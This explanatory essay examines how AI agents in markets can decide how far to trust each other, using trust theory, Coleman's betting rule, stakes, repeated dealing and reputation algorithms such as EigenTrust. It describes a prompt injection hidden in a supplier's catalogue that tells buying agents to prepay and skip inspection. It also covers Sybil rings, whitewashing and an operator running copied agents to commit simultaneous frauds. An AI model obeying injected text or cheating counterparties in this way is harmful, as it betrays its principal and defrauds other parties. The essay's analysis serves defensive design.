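# What Kind of Trust Should AI Agents Extend to One Another

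## What it means for one AI agent to trust another

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting with some independence. For example, a system is an agent if, when told to find a cheaper supplier, it searches the web, writes to vendors and places an order, but a chatbot that only answers a question is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use at the end of 2025, uses a similar definition, which requires a system to work towards a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, manage at least three tool calls on its own, and change something in the world beyond the conversation. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for.

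AI agents increasingly delegate parts of a task to other agents, buy from them, bargain with them, and act on what they report. Each time, one agent (the trustor) takes a risk by relying on another (the trustee) and has to decide how much effort to put into checking it. Often no human reviews the exchange. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points to ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents take on the roles of a software company's staff. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, with little checking of whether the content makes sense, so an early mistake can pass through many later steps.

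Economists, sociologists and organization scholars have studied the same problem among people and firms for decades. Their concepts are the natural starting point, though these scholars did not have in mind trustees that an operator can copy or reset.

### Where agents meet

The mildest setting is a team of agents working for one principal. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set a team of agents, all running its model Claude, to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's technical report, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them, while humans occasionally commented on priorities. The work took eleven days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems. No agent on such a team has an obvious reason to cheat another, so the main worry is error. A program verified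 the proofs, but the agents still had to judge whether the intermediate statements were well chosen, because a bad one could waste another agent's effort.

Trusting another agent is harder when the two work for different organizations. When a retailer's agent reorders stock from a wholesaler's agent, the retailer wants a low price and the wholesaler wants a high one. Still, the two firms usually know each other and have a contract they can go to court over.

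In an open market, the parties may have none of this. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests how trade between agents might work. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In the version of the market that counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, negotiating in ordinary language without going back to their humans for approval. But a market of strangers would lack the advantages of this one, where the humans were colleagues who met afterwards to swap the goods and the company had not set things up to be especially competitive.

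Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent meets a supplier's agent, and neither the buying agent nor the manufacturer has dealt with this supplier before. The supplier's agent offers parts at a good price and promises that they meet the specification. If they do, the manufacturer gains 20 from the deal, and if they don't, it loses 80. If the buying agent declines, the manufacturer neither gains nor loses anything. The buying agent has to decide before the parts arrive, based on the other agent's promise and whatever else it can find out.

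### Trust, reliance, cooperation and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Being vulnerable means that the trustor has something to lose. The willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. An agent can be willing to rely on another without actually doing so. For example, a buying agent might be willing to rely on a supplier but turn down the deal because it has found a better price elsewhere.

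Three years later, in *Not so different after all*, Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and colleagues (1998) looked for an understanding of trust that several disciplines could share. They defined trust as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's "intentions or behavior" (quoted in full in Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*). The phrase "psychological state" is awkward to apply to software. The word "or" is more helpful, because it allows a trustor to expect good behavior from a party without any theory of what that party intends.

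The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further factor, but disagree about what the factor is. It gives the example of a person who relies on an alarm clock and is disappointed, but not betrayed, when it fails. The buying agent merely relies, in this sense, on the software that transfers its payment. Depending on the supplier's agent is different because that agent chooses among courses of action, some of which are bad for the buyer.

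Cooperation can occur without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a coworker he does not trust, because a powerful manager will punish the coworker for harming him. The employee appears to trust the coworker, but he perceives no risk. Similarly, the buying agent could deal with a supplier it believed was dishonest if a bank held the money until an inspector approved the parts.

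Mayer and colleagues also count it as cooperation without trust when the other party's own motives plainly lead it to do what the trustor wants. Read strictly, this would exclude much of what people call trust in business, and the economist Oliver Williamson did object to calling calculated reliance trust. But penalties and incentives seldom remove all the risk. An inspector misses some bad parts, and a court may take two years to rule. If the trustor can still lose, and goes ahead because it expects the other party to perform, it makes sense to call that trust.

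Trust is also different from predictability. Mayer and colleagues mention the boss who always "shoots the messenger." His employees know exactly how he will react, so they won't risk bringing him bad news. Likewise, a supplier's agent that exploits every gap in a contract is predictable but not trustworthy.

Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, while trust is an attitude of the trustor, and either often exists without the other. A skilled swindler enjoys trust that he does not deserve, and an honest supplier new to the market may deserve trust that nobody has grounds to give it. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a supplier may be excellent at castings and hopeless at electronics. Benevolence is the wish to do this particular trustor good, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping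 to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

These qualities can vary independently. A junior employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who knows the company well and has a spotless record, because if she has no attachment to him, she may use the information for the company's benefit. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, since a trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. At its first meeting with the supplier's agent, the buying agent has no evidence of that agent's benevolence.

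### Disposition and propensity

Whether one party trusts another depends partly on the trustor's own general readiness to rely on others before it has evidence about them, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. People vary in it with their upbringing, personality and culture, and at one extreme it becomes blind trust. It also helps decide doubtful cases, such as whether an employee trusts a manager who has always looked after him but has treated others badly.

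A disposition, by contrast, is a trustee's stable tendency to act in a certain way, even when nobody is checking. The supplier's agent has such a disposition if it would offer sound parts even to a buyer who never inspects anything. If the buying agent accepts the first friendly offer from any stranger, it has a high propensity to trust, which a dishonest seller could exploit.

AI systems differ both in their baseline caution and in how much they trust other agents, so a measure of trust has to separate the two. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, did this with a game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and acting on a wrong answer can be fatal. Chen first measured each model's baseline caution, which is how often it checked its teammates when it carried no memory from one game to the next. The models' averages ranged from about two checks per game to about six. Chen counted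 as trust only a drop below that baseline after a teammate had built up a good record.

### Whether trust requires motives or feelings

Several philosophers would object that none of this is trust. For Annette Baier, whose work set much of the modern debate, trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which is why a person who lets us down can betray us and a clock cannot. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that someone who depends on another person to act selfishly, and fully expects it, does not trust him. Richard Holton focuses instead on the trustor's stance. He holds that to trust someone is to treat him as responsible for what he does and to be ready to feel betrayed by him. If AI agents have no goodwill and feel nothing, then no one can trust them in Baier's sense, and they cannot trust anyone in Holton's.

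The goodwill view reflects a serious worry that someone can be reliable for the wrong reasons. Russell Hardin held that a trustworthy person wants to keep the relationship going, and so counts the trustor's interests among his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He may treat them well for years, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

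Other accounts, which their critics call risk-assessment views, require only that the trustee be willing to do the thing, for whatever reason. Critics usually object that these views cannot distinguish trust from mere reliance. Katherine Hawley's account avoids this objection without requiring a particular motive. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whether or not that commitment motivates them. A role can be enough to create a commitment. A supplier that has accepted an order has one, for example, and its agent can act in accordance with it or fail to.

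A modest definition of trust is enough for dealings between AI agents. One agent trusts another when it leaves itself open to loss from the other's choices because it expects those choices to go well. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) reasons similarly that handing a task to an AI agent means voluntarily accepting risk, based on beliefs about its behavior, "with or without consciousness". Chen likewise makes no claim about what the models believe and looks only at whether they pay for a check.

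The working sense of trust still excludes the alarm clock, because the trustee must be something that makes choices. Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), defines an agent, natural or artificial, as something that perceives its surroundings, represents them internally and acts to pursue goals. He excludes the machines that route internet traffic because they have too little freedom to decide, although people sometimes describe them as cooperating.

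Judging trust by behavior has a drawback. Lewicki and colleagues point out that researchers who infer trust from cooperative choices can mistake other things for it, such as a slip or boredom. Likewise, an agent that skips a check may have run short of budget. The motives that interest philosophers also matter in practice. The employer's reasons matter because they predict what he will do once his daydreams change. An agent's reasons for good conduct matter in the same way, because an agent that deals honestly only under inspection will stop when the inspections stop.

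### Three grounds for trust

Researchers who study organizations have proposed several grounds that could justify the buying agent in going ahead. Pablo, London and Khalfan (2016) credit Rousseau and colleagues with dividing trust into three forms, the first of which rests on calculation.

Calculative trust means relying on another agent when the expected gain justifies it, given that agent's incentives and how likely it is to perform. The buying agent would estimate how likely the supplier is to send good parts, given what it stands to lose by sending bad ones.

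Institution-based trust depends on rules, credentials, guarantors and enforcement from outside the two parties. With this kind of trust, the buying agent would ask who has certified the supplier and who pays if the parts fail.

Relational trust is based on a particular party's commitment, which the trustor knows from past dealings with it. The buying agent would review earlier orders, especially any where the supplier compensated for a loss without being forced to.

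Among people, one ground for trust can grow out of another. In one family of models that Lewicki and colleagues review, trust starts with calculation, strengthens as the parties get to know each other, and may end in an emotional bond and shared values. This development depends on both parties remaining who they are and remembering what happened between them.

### How AI agents differ from people

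Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that AI agents come to a market with no reputation to lose, no court to turn to, and "no colleague who remembers them". Some of this is a lack of institutions, which people could build, but the rest follows from the nature of agents.

An operator can make many copies of an agent, and the copies tend to behave similarly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for a new branch of code. This similarity is useful because experience with one copy is some evidence about the others. But it also means that a trick that fools one buying agent will probably fool every other buying agent built on the same model with similar instructions.

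An operator can also restart an agent without its memory, or never give it memory that lasts beyond the task. The supplier's agent that made a promise on Monday may have no record of it on Tuesday. The firm behind it may keep records, but then the firm provides the continuity. A seller can also cheat the same buying agent twice if that agent has no memory of the first time.

An agent can also change its identity more easily than a person can. A human fraudster who changes his name still has the same face and past, and moving to another town takes effort, but an agent's operator may need only a new account. The operator can even open hundreds of accounts at once and have them vouch for one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

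Developers can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent's name, account and writing style stay the same. A record of two hundred good deliveries may therefore be partly the work of an earlier model. Chen accounts for this by attributing every finding to a "snapshot", a dated release of a model, rather than to a company or product line.

The last difference, which has no close human counterpart, is that an agent built on a language model receives its principal's instructions as text, just as it receives web pages, messages and catalogues, with no guarantee that it will keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow instructions its principal did not give. The supplier's catalogue might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling any purchasing agent to pay in advance and skip the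 inspection. Unlike an ordinary lie, which works by giving the buying agent a false belief about the parts, an injected instruction can change what the agent is trying to do without changing its beliefs about the parts. The supplier's agent is open to the same attack, so a third party could make it cheat a buyer even if its developer had trained it well and its principal meant to deliver.

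## Calculative trust and the other agent's incentives

The sociologist James Coleman compared trusting someone to placing a bet. Three numbers matter: the chance p that the other party performs, the gain G if it does, and the loss L if it does not. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, writes Coleman's rule of 1990 as an inequality. The trustor should rely on the other party when

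pG > (1 − p)L

The left side is the gain multiplied by its probability, and the right side is the loss multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives a threshold of L/(G + L). The buying agent considering a stranger's parts could gain 20 or lose 80, so it should accept only if p exceeds 0.8. If it accepts, it gains 10 on average when p is 0.9 and loses 10 on average when p is 0.7.

Furlong notes that G and L stand for utility rather than money. If a loss of 80 would close the manufacturer's factory, it weighs more than four times as much as a gain of 20, so the threshold rises above 0.8.

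Furlong reports a version of the rule, by Humphrey and Schmitz, that accounts for safeguards by subtracting their cost from the gain. Suppose the buying agent can pay 5 for insurance that covers half the loss. Its gain falls to 15 and its loss, counting the premium, to 45, so it needs a p of only 0.75. At a premium of 15, it would need a p of about 0.92 and would do better without the insurance.

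The probability applies to one promise made in particular circumstances, not to the supplier in general. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Furlong quotes, warned that with the wrong incentives "even a trustworthy person can be relied upon to be untrustworthy".

### The shipowner's loan

Coleman's example was a loan to a Norwegian shipowner who needed to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairing his ship. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department agreed to lend him £200,000 without a signed contract. For Coleman, this was clearly a case of trust and also a bet that a rational banker would take.

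To illustrate with invented figures, if Hambros expected to earn £5,000 on the loan and could lose the whole sum, it needed to be about 98% sure of repayment. If the loan would also bring in future business worth £15,000, 91% was enough.

Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, accepted that the banker had calculated but objected to calling the result trust. He argued that the bank lent because it knew the shipowner better than other banks did and had the best prospect of future business with him. He thought the word "trust" was "redundant at best" in commerce because it adds nothing to such an explanation. He called calculative trust a contradiction in terms and kept the word mainly for family, friends and lovers.

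Williamson used "calculativeness" to mean that the parties know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth their cost, and go ahead only if they expect a net gain, choosing the partner who offers the largest one. A buying agent that follows Coleman's rule closely fits this description, so Williamson's objection applies to it as much as to the banker. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, extends the objection to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because that definition also rests on an expectation about what the other party will do.

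Williamson also had a practical worry that if social scientists describe hard bargaining in friendly language, "only the innocents are taken in". In a companion article, *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), he proposed speaking of "credible commitment" instead. There he described an exchange by its price, hazards and safeguards, which the parties settle together. A supplier that faces a hazard will charge less if the buyer provides a safeguard against it. He also accepted some breaches, since a well-designed contract allows for conditions in which performing would be wasteful.

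Williamson's advice is sound for anyone who builds agents. A label such as "trusted supplier" in an agent's instructions doesn't show what the supplier would lose by cheating. But the case for dropping the word altogether is weaker. Cohen points out that Williamson never worked out the banker's expected return. Williamson assumed that calculation best explains economic behavior, then found a case it could plausibly explain. Hambros also had no safeguard, so it was still exposed to a loss.

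The legal scholar Richard Craswell (1993) commented on Williamson's article in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, published in the same volume of the journal. He defended the view that a calculative theory can hold whatever people have in mind when they trust. If they always act as a calculating person would, he argued, an analyst can model them as if they had calculated. On this view, "trust" can name a kind of behavior that calculation explains. Craswell also raised the danger of "spillover", in which people who calculate all day can no longer stop when they get home. Williamson replied in the same volume with *Calculated Trust*.

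The "as if" defense suits AI agents because nobody has to know what goes on inside them to use it. But it requires that their behavior follow the incentives, and whether it does is a factual question about each system.

### When nobody knows the odds

Coleman's rule takes p as given. The sociologist Lucien Karpik objects that Williamson assumes "a common calculative space" and "a shared observational world", which means roughly that the parties can weigh their options on one scale and see the same facts. Without these, people have to use judgment, which Karpik thinks Williamson confuses with calculation.

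Other critics draw on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds can be measured, as an insurer can do from records of thousands of house fires, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Heim (2013), in *How much Trust can Economists Cope with?*, argues that Williamson treats uncertain situations as if the risks were measurable, and that assuming opportunism helps him do this by letting him plan for the worst case. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, concludes more constructively that full safeguards leave no room for betrayal, but under uncertainty even a party that calculates remains exposed to it. Möllering, reviewing two decades of this debate, including 432 articles that cite Williamson, identifies the experience of uncertainty as one of its pivotal issues.

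Part of the uncertainty arises because the other party is also guessing. Furlong describes a game in which two strangers choose at the same moment whether to be honest. If both are honest, each gets 20, and if both cheat, each gets 10. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 15 and the honest player gets 5. A player with an honest partner does better by being honest, but each should cheat if it thinks the other's chance of being honest is below one half. Each player's estimate p of the other's honesty therefore depends on the other's estimate. More computing power does not resolve this circularity, but a shared rule can, as when drivers at a crossing all give way to traffic from the right.

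Calculation is possible even without a track record, because anyone can assign a subjective probability to any event, and a language model will readily give one when asked. But the probability is useful only if it is calibrated, so that suppliers keep about 80% of the promises to which the model assigns a probability of 0.8. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, found little research on whether AI systems' beliefs are calibrated or how the systems update them.

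The rule still helps when p is unclear, because an agent can use it to calculate how high p must be for trust to be worthwhile. The buying agent may not know whether the supplier's chance of performing is 0.7 or 0.9, but it can work out that it needs at least 0.8 and ask what would justify that much confidence. One possible answer is that the supplier would lose by cheating.

### An interest in the other party's interests

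The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on one such loss, losing a relationship the trustee wants to keep. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that you "encapsulate" my interests in your own.

Despite the case of the daydreaming employer, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theory may still explain trust between people who can predict little about each other's motives beyond their self-interest. Two agents that work for different firms and have just met are often in that position.

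Hardin does not count every interest in performing as a basis for trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume he edited, reports his view that I do not trust you when I hold a gun to your head, although I know that you have an overwhelming interest in obeying me. The distinction matters to the buying agent because a supplier that wants the next order has a reason to warn the buyer about a defect that no contract mentions, while one that only fears a penalty just has a reason to avoid whatever triggers the penalty.

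### Repeated dealing

The standard model of a continuing relationship is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Furlong's version, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves eight. If only one confesses, that suspect serves three months and the other serves ten years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess if the game is played only once.

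Now the same two suspects face this choice repeatedly, with no known last round. One announces a "trigger" strategy of staying silent until the other confesses, and always confessing after that. If the other suspect believes this, staying silent becomes the better choice.

The buying agent can adopt the same strategy by ordering from the supplier until it receives bad parts and then never again. Suppose that whatever the buyer loses through cheating goes to the supplier. Bad parts take the buyer from a gain of 20 to a loss of 80, so the supplier's one-off gain g is 100. Let v be what the relationship is worth to the supplier in each period, say 10, and let δ be the weight that it puts on the next period compared with this one. A supplier that cheats gives up v in every later period, which is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, or δv/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating does not pay if

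g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With g at 100 and v at 10, δ must be at least 0.91. If orders come every week, interest hardly matters, and δ is roughly the chance that another order will follow. At 0.91, the supplier can expect about ten more orders, and their profit of 10 each adds up to the 100 it could take now. The two suspects would need a δ of only about 0.1, because confessing alone saves a suspect nine months once but adds seven years to the sentence in every later round.

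The value v is how much more the supplier gains from this customer than from the next best use of its capacity. If other buyers would take the same parts at the same price, v is close to zero, however many orders the manufacturer places. The punishment must also last. If the buying agent stays away for only five orders, the supplier loses at most 50 and still comes out ahead. A permanent boycott deters better, but it also means that one honest mistake ends a good relationship.

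### Stakes

A supplier that expects no second order may still behave well if it has put down a stake, which is money or another asset that it forfeits if it is found to have cheated. Let B be the size of the stake and q the chance of detection. The stake deters cheating when

qB ≥ g

If a supplier's gain from cheating, g, is 100 and inspectors catch one cheat in four, its stake, B, must be at least 400, assuming it keeps the gain even when caught. If it must also hand back the 100, a stake of 300 is enough.

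Honest suppliers may resent the demand. Williamson thought that most traders rarely think about cheating, but he answered this objection with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that sanctions exist to guarantee that people who would obey anyway are not sacrificed to those who would not.

But honest suppliers also bear much of the cost. If a supplier could earn 10% a year on its money, locking up 400 for three months costs it 10, which is its whole profit on the order. If inspectors wrongly condemn 2% of good deliveries, it can expect to lose another 8. It will either charge more or turn the order down. A buyer that insists on large stakes may therefore end up dealing mainly with large firms that have cash to spare, which are not necessarily the most honest.

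Even a sufficient stake does not bring p to 1, because incentives cannot prevent mistakes the supplier cannot avoid. Suppose a supplier succeeds nine times in ten when it tries to perform and always fails when it does not try. If the buying agent is certain that the incentive works, p is 0.9 and it should accept. If it is only 85% sure, p falls to about 0.77 and it should decline.

### How a cheat gets around the incentives

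The repeated-dealing condition fails when a last deal is planned. If a supplier knows that it will close on Friday, δ is zero for Thursday's order, and no future profit deters it from cheating. If both sides know the date, the problem spreads to earlier orders. The buyer will refuse the last order because it expects to be cheated, which makes the order before it the last, and so on back to the first order. A buying agent is in greater danger when only the supplier knows the date. An operator can schedule an agent's retirement weeks ahead while the agent continues to discuss next year's orders.

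A supplier can also choose a profitable moment to leave. If the buying agent grows confident and places an order ten times as large, g rises to 1,000. If v stays at 10, the δ needed to keep the supplier honest rises from 0.91 to 0.99. The buyer can limit this danger by capping order size. A stake also helps, provided someone holds it until hidden defects have had time to appear.

A stake is a weaker deterrent when the same sum backs many simultaneous deals. Suppose the supplier with 400 at stake cheats two buyers at once, each for 100. If the two inspections are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is about 44%. The supplier gains 200 and can expect to lose only 175, so a stake that was just sufficient for one deal is too small for two. With ten deals, it gains 1,000 and cannot lose more than 400 even if every inspector catches it. Ten simultaneous frauds would take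 a human trader some organizing, but an operator can run them by starting ten copies of an agent. Each copy truthfully tells its buyer that 400 is on deposit, so the buyer also has to know what else the deposit covers.

Both conditions also depend on detection. If the chance of catching a cheat is one in a hundred, the stake must be 10,000, and if it is zero, no stake is large enough. Repeated dealing also deters less when detection is poor, because a buyer does not walk away from fraud it has not noticed. If q, the chance of detection, is 0.25, the threshold for δ rises from 0.91 to about 0.98. An average detection rate is misleading because a cheat chooses its method. If inspectors find nine in ten parts of the wrong size but only one in twenty made of a cheaper alloy, the cheat will use the alloy. The buying agent should then set q at 0.05 and ask for a stake of 2,000.

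So far, the party that decides to cheat has also been the one that loses the stake. With AI agents, these can be different parties. If a third-party attacker uses prompt injection to make the supplier's agent ship scrap, the supplier forfeits the stake and the attacker loses nothing. The stake still gives the supplier a reason to protect its agent beforehand, but it doesn't deter the attacker.

An agent can fail to serve its firm's interests even when no one has attacked it. Hadfield and Koh explain that although developers build AI systems to optimize, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite experiments in which language models chose like the rational agents in economics textbooks, and other work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable. They add that people may reprogram an agent's preferences during a deal. A buyer that relies on a stake therefore assumes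 both that the supplier's firm would mind losing the money and that its agent acts accordingly.

Some adversaries do not want money. If a competitor values stopping the manufacturer's factory at 5,000, its g is 5,000, whatever it earns on the parts. At a detection rate of one in four, it would take a stake of 20,000 to deter it. For someone set on doing harm whatever they lose, there may be no stake large enough, and a stake of 400 only adds an average of 100 to the cost of the attack. The buying agent's better protection is to limit L, for example by keeping spare parts in stock.

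### What the calculation requires

An AI agent can easily do the arithmetic that calculative trust requires, but the inputs are hard to get, and a dishonest supplier influences most of them.

| Input | Where the buying agent can get it | How an opponent can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of performance, p | Past deliveries and other buyers' reports | Build up a good record on small orders, or invent one |
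| Buyer's gain, G | Its principal's valuation of the parts, less the price | Promise better parts than it will send |
| Buyer's loss, L | Its principal's production plans | Play down the damage that a faulty part could do |
| Supplier's gain from cheating, g | An estimate of the supplier's costs | Conceal a payment from a rival, or a wish to do harm |
| Future value, v and δ | The pattern of past orders | Talk of a long future while planning to leave |
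| Chance of detection, q | Tests of the inspectors on known defects | Choose the defect that they are least likely to find |
| Stake, B | Whoever holds the money | Pledge the same money to several buyers |

G is the easiest entry for a supplier to inflate, even though the buyer's own gain and loss look like the safest entries because they concern its own business. If the supplier promises parts that would be worth 20 more at the same price, G doubles to 40 and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.67. Only an honest supplier has to pay for that improvement, because a cheat never intends to deliver the parts. An unusually good offer should therefore make the buying agent lower p as well as raise G.

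Errors in L do similar damage. Suppose the supplier's agent persuades the buying agent that faulty parts would cost it 40 instead of 80, and the buying agent puts p at 0.75. It expects to earn 5 by accepting but will lose 5 on average. An agent can guard against this by taking G and L from its principal before it starts talking to the supplier, and by refusing to change them on the supplier's word.

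The buying agent often knows p only as a range. If the range runs from 0.6 to 0.9, Coleman's rule can't settle the decision, because the threshold of 0.8 lies inside it. The buying agent could order a tenth of the parts first, risking about 8 instead of 80, and decide on the rest after testing those. But a supplier planning to cheat on the larger order would make sure that the first batch was perfect.

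## Reputation as evidence about an unknown agent

If other buyers publish how their orders from a supplier turned out, a buying agent that has never dealt with that supplier can use those results to estimate p, the chance that the next order will go well.

### From a record to an estimate

Suppose other buyers report r good outcomes and s bad ones. The simplest estimate is the share of good outcomes, but that gives a supplier with a single good delivery a perfect score and a newcomer no score at all. The beta reputation score avoids both problems by adding one imaginary outcome of each kind:

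(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5. A supplier with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 0.75, and one with 18 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.95.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) takes its formula from statistics. The formula starts with every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each report makes higher or lower rates more probable, and the score is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probability after all the reports.

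Two suppliers can have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. A supplier with two good deliveries and no bad ones also scores 0.75, but one bad delivery would lower its score to 0.6, while the supplier with ten past orders would drop only to 0.69. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it.

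The buying agent from the earlier example needs p above 0.8, so it would turn a newcomer away. Four good deliveries are enough to raise the estimate for a supplier to 0.83. That estimate is fair only if the next order resembles the earlier ones and the supplier has no reason to treat it differently.

Suppliers also change over time. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this with a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of every old report each time a new one arrives. After 25 good deliveries, it takes 26 bad ones to bring a supplier's score below 0.5 if nothing is forgotten, but only seven if the factor is 0.9. But with this factor, even a supplier that never fails can't score above about 0.92.

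### How to get a good score without deserving it

A dishonest agent can earn a score of 0.95 by trading honestly when little is at stake. Suppose it completes 18 trades worth 1 each, then accepts an order worth 100 and ships scrap. Its score falls only to 0.90, which still looks acceptable, so it can cheat three more buyers before its score drops below 0.8.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on larger transactions. If an order worth 100 counts as one full outcome and a trade worth 1 counts as a hundredth of one, the 18 trades raise the score from 0.5 to only 0.54. To earn a high score, the cheat would first have to fill several large orders properly. That makes the fraud more expensive, though it may still be profitable if the last order is big enough.

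Operators can also invent the record. A supplier with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25. In a Sybil attack, its operator could raise that score above 0.8 by opening 34 false accounts and having each report a good delivery. Damaging a competitor takes fewer false reports. Four false complaints lower the score of an honest supplier with 18 good deliveries to 0.79, and 19 lower it below a newcomer's score.

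Collusive praise is harder to spot because the raters can be real traders. If two sellers buy cheap items from each other and each receives 18 positive ratings, both end up with a score of 0.95. Asking for proof of payment doesn't expose them, since the payments were real, even though they cancel out. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just in time. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making some honest sales.

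### Weighting a rating by the rater's own standing

An obvious response is to give more weight to raters who have themselves behaved well. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, develops this idea for file-sharing networks, where computers called peers download files from one another and malicious peers offer fakes.

1. Each peer takes the number of good files it has received from another peer and subtracts the number of bad ones. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
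2. The peer divides these results by their total, so that it has exactly one unit of trust to give out. With a result of 30 for peer A and 10 for peer B, it gives A 0.75 and B 0.25.
3. To judge peer C, which it has never met, it asks A and B and weights their answers by its trust in them. If A gives C 0.4 and B gives C 0.8, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.5.
4. It then consults the peers that A and B trust, the peers those trust, and so on. After enough rounds, all peers arrive at the same list of scores.
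5. In every round, a fixed share of all trust, a, goes to a few peers that everyone has reason to trust from the start, such as the network's designers.

Written as a formula, the score t of peer k in each new round is

tₖ = (1 − a)(c₁ₖt₁ + c₂ₖt₂ + …) + aeₖ

Here c₁ₖ is the share of peer 1's trust that goes to k, and t₁ is peer 1's score from the previous round. The last term, eₖ, is k's share of the trust reserved for the pre-trusted peers. It is zero for all other peers.

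The fifth step defeats a ring of false identities. If nobody outside the ring trusts its members, they have no score to pass to one another. Suppose they deceive one honest peer into giving them a tenth of its trust, and a is 0.2. Trust worth 0.08 of that peer's score enters the ring, and a fifth of it leaves each time the members pass it round, so the ring's scores add up to at most 0.4 of the honest peer's score. Adding a thousand more false identities only splits the same 0.4 among more names. Similarly, *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorizing payments in open agent markets, prevents new Sybil identities from increasing the amount of credit that honest agents extend to their part of the network.

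Malicious complaints also do less harm, because a peer can withhold its own trust but cannot reduce the trust that others give. As a result, however, EigenTrust treats a peer with a terrible record the same as one that nobody has met.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations. When 40% of peers were malicious and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were fakes without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest peers' mistakes. The attackers had the most effect when half the files they sent were genuine, which raised the share of fakes to 28%.

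Attackers did better still by dividing the labor. Some malicious peers, the spies, served only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to partners that served only fakes. With spies, the attackers could place 5,000 fakes by uploading 400 genuine files, while the half-honest strategy required more than 1,000. The spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that a peer that is honest about files is also honest about other peers. An operator with many agents could easily do the same by running one excellent supplier mainly to recommend the others. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that their algorithm does not address a peer that sends one infected file in every hundred.

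The simulated network sent 10% of requests to peers with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance. An attacker with thousands of new identities could crowd out the honest newcomers in that group. The proposed fix was to require each new user to solve a puzzle that computers cannot, such as reading text in an image. This would not help in a market where the honest newcomers are also computers, because they would fail the test too.

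### Starting again under a new name

A supplier with 18 good outcomes and 19 bad ones scores 0.49. If it can register again for free under a new name, it starts over at 0.5 with no visible history. Researchers call this whitewashing. The worst records disappear from the market, and an unknown name may belong to a supplier that has cheated before, so 0.5 can be too generous a score for a newcomer.

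*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm to everyone else when people can change their names freely. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Players can see the full history of any name, but they can change their own name for free, and occasionally someone cheats by mistake.

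When names are permanent, almost everyone cooperates, because players can punish whoever cheated in the last round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning under a new one. Players can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players cheat them some of the time. A cheater who changed names would have to go through this again, so staying honest is the better choice.

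An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to deter cheating, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to take something from newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where mistakes happen. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats and then punishing them all would not be much kinder in such a population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, which would set off the punishment.

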